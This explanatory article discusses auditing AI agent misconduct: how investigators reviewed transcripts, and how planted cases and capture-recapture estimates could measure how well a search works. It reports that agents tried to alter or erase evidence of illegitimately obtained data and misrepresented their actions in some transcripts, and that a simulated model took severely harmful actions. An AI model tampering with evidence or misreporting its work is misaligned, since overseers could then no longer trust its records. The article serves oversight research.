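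The investigators had far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They returned to OpenAI twice, partly because their first sets of transcripts were incomplete. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the transcripts, referred to a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. A mistake like that could change which agent appears to have started the misbehavior.

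The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would search each transcript for the first appearance of the secret data and disqualify any agent that had obtained it illegitimately, so they looked for ways to alter or erase the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misrepresented the agent's actions in some places, though always on a small scale. An onset method that relies on such a transcript could pick a step after the true onset or find no onset at all. Checking the result would require records that the agent couldn't change.

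METR wants investigators to have much deeper access in future. According to The Decoder, this would include complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved, which replay requires.

### Planted cases and a second search

A company could measure its search more convincingly by having a separate team plant bad transcripts in the archive, without telling the searchers how many there are, what they contain or where they are. If the search found all 29 of 29 independent planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind would be at least 90% with 95% confidence. The team has to plant the cases before anyone selects transcripts, because the July search failed at the selection step. The cases should also have different causes, and some should include reasoning that makes the misconduct sound harmless.

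Anthropic already has runs that could be used for these tests. In its simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. But another model was trying to provoke misbehavior in those runs, and simulated environments can contain signs that they aren't real. A search might find the planted runs by those signs rather than by the misbehavior, so the archive would also need harmless runs from the same simulator.

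Two independent searches can estimate how many real incidents remain undiscovered. If one finds $a$ incidents, the other finds $b$ and they have $c$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many incidents two searches have missed. If the searches find 12 and 10 incidents, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

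Anthropic's two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of four incidents, with none undiscovered. That estimate is worthless because the second search was designed around the results of the first.

The estimate is also too low when both searches tend to miss the same incidents, even if the teams never speak to each other. In the earlier example with 100 incidents, two searches that each catch 90% of the conspicuous cases and 10% of the quiet ones would find 58 each, with 49 in common, for an estimated total of 69. The two searches should therefore use different evidence. One could read the transcripts while the other examines network records, which don't depend on how the agent explained its actions.
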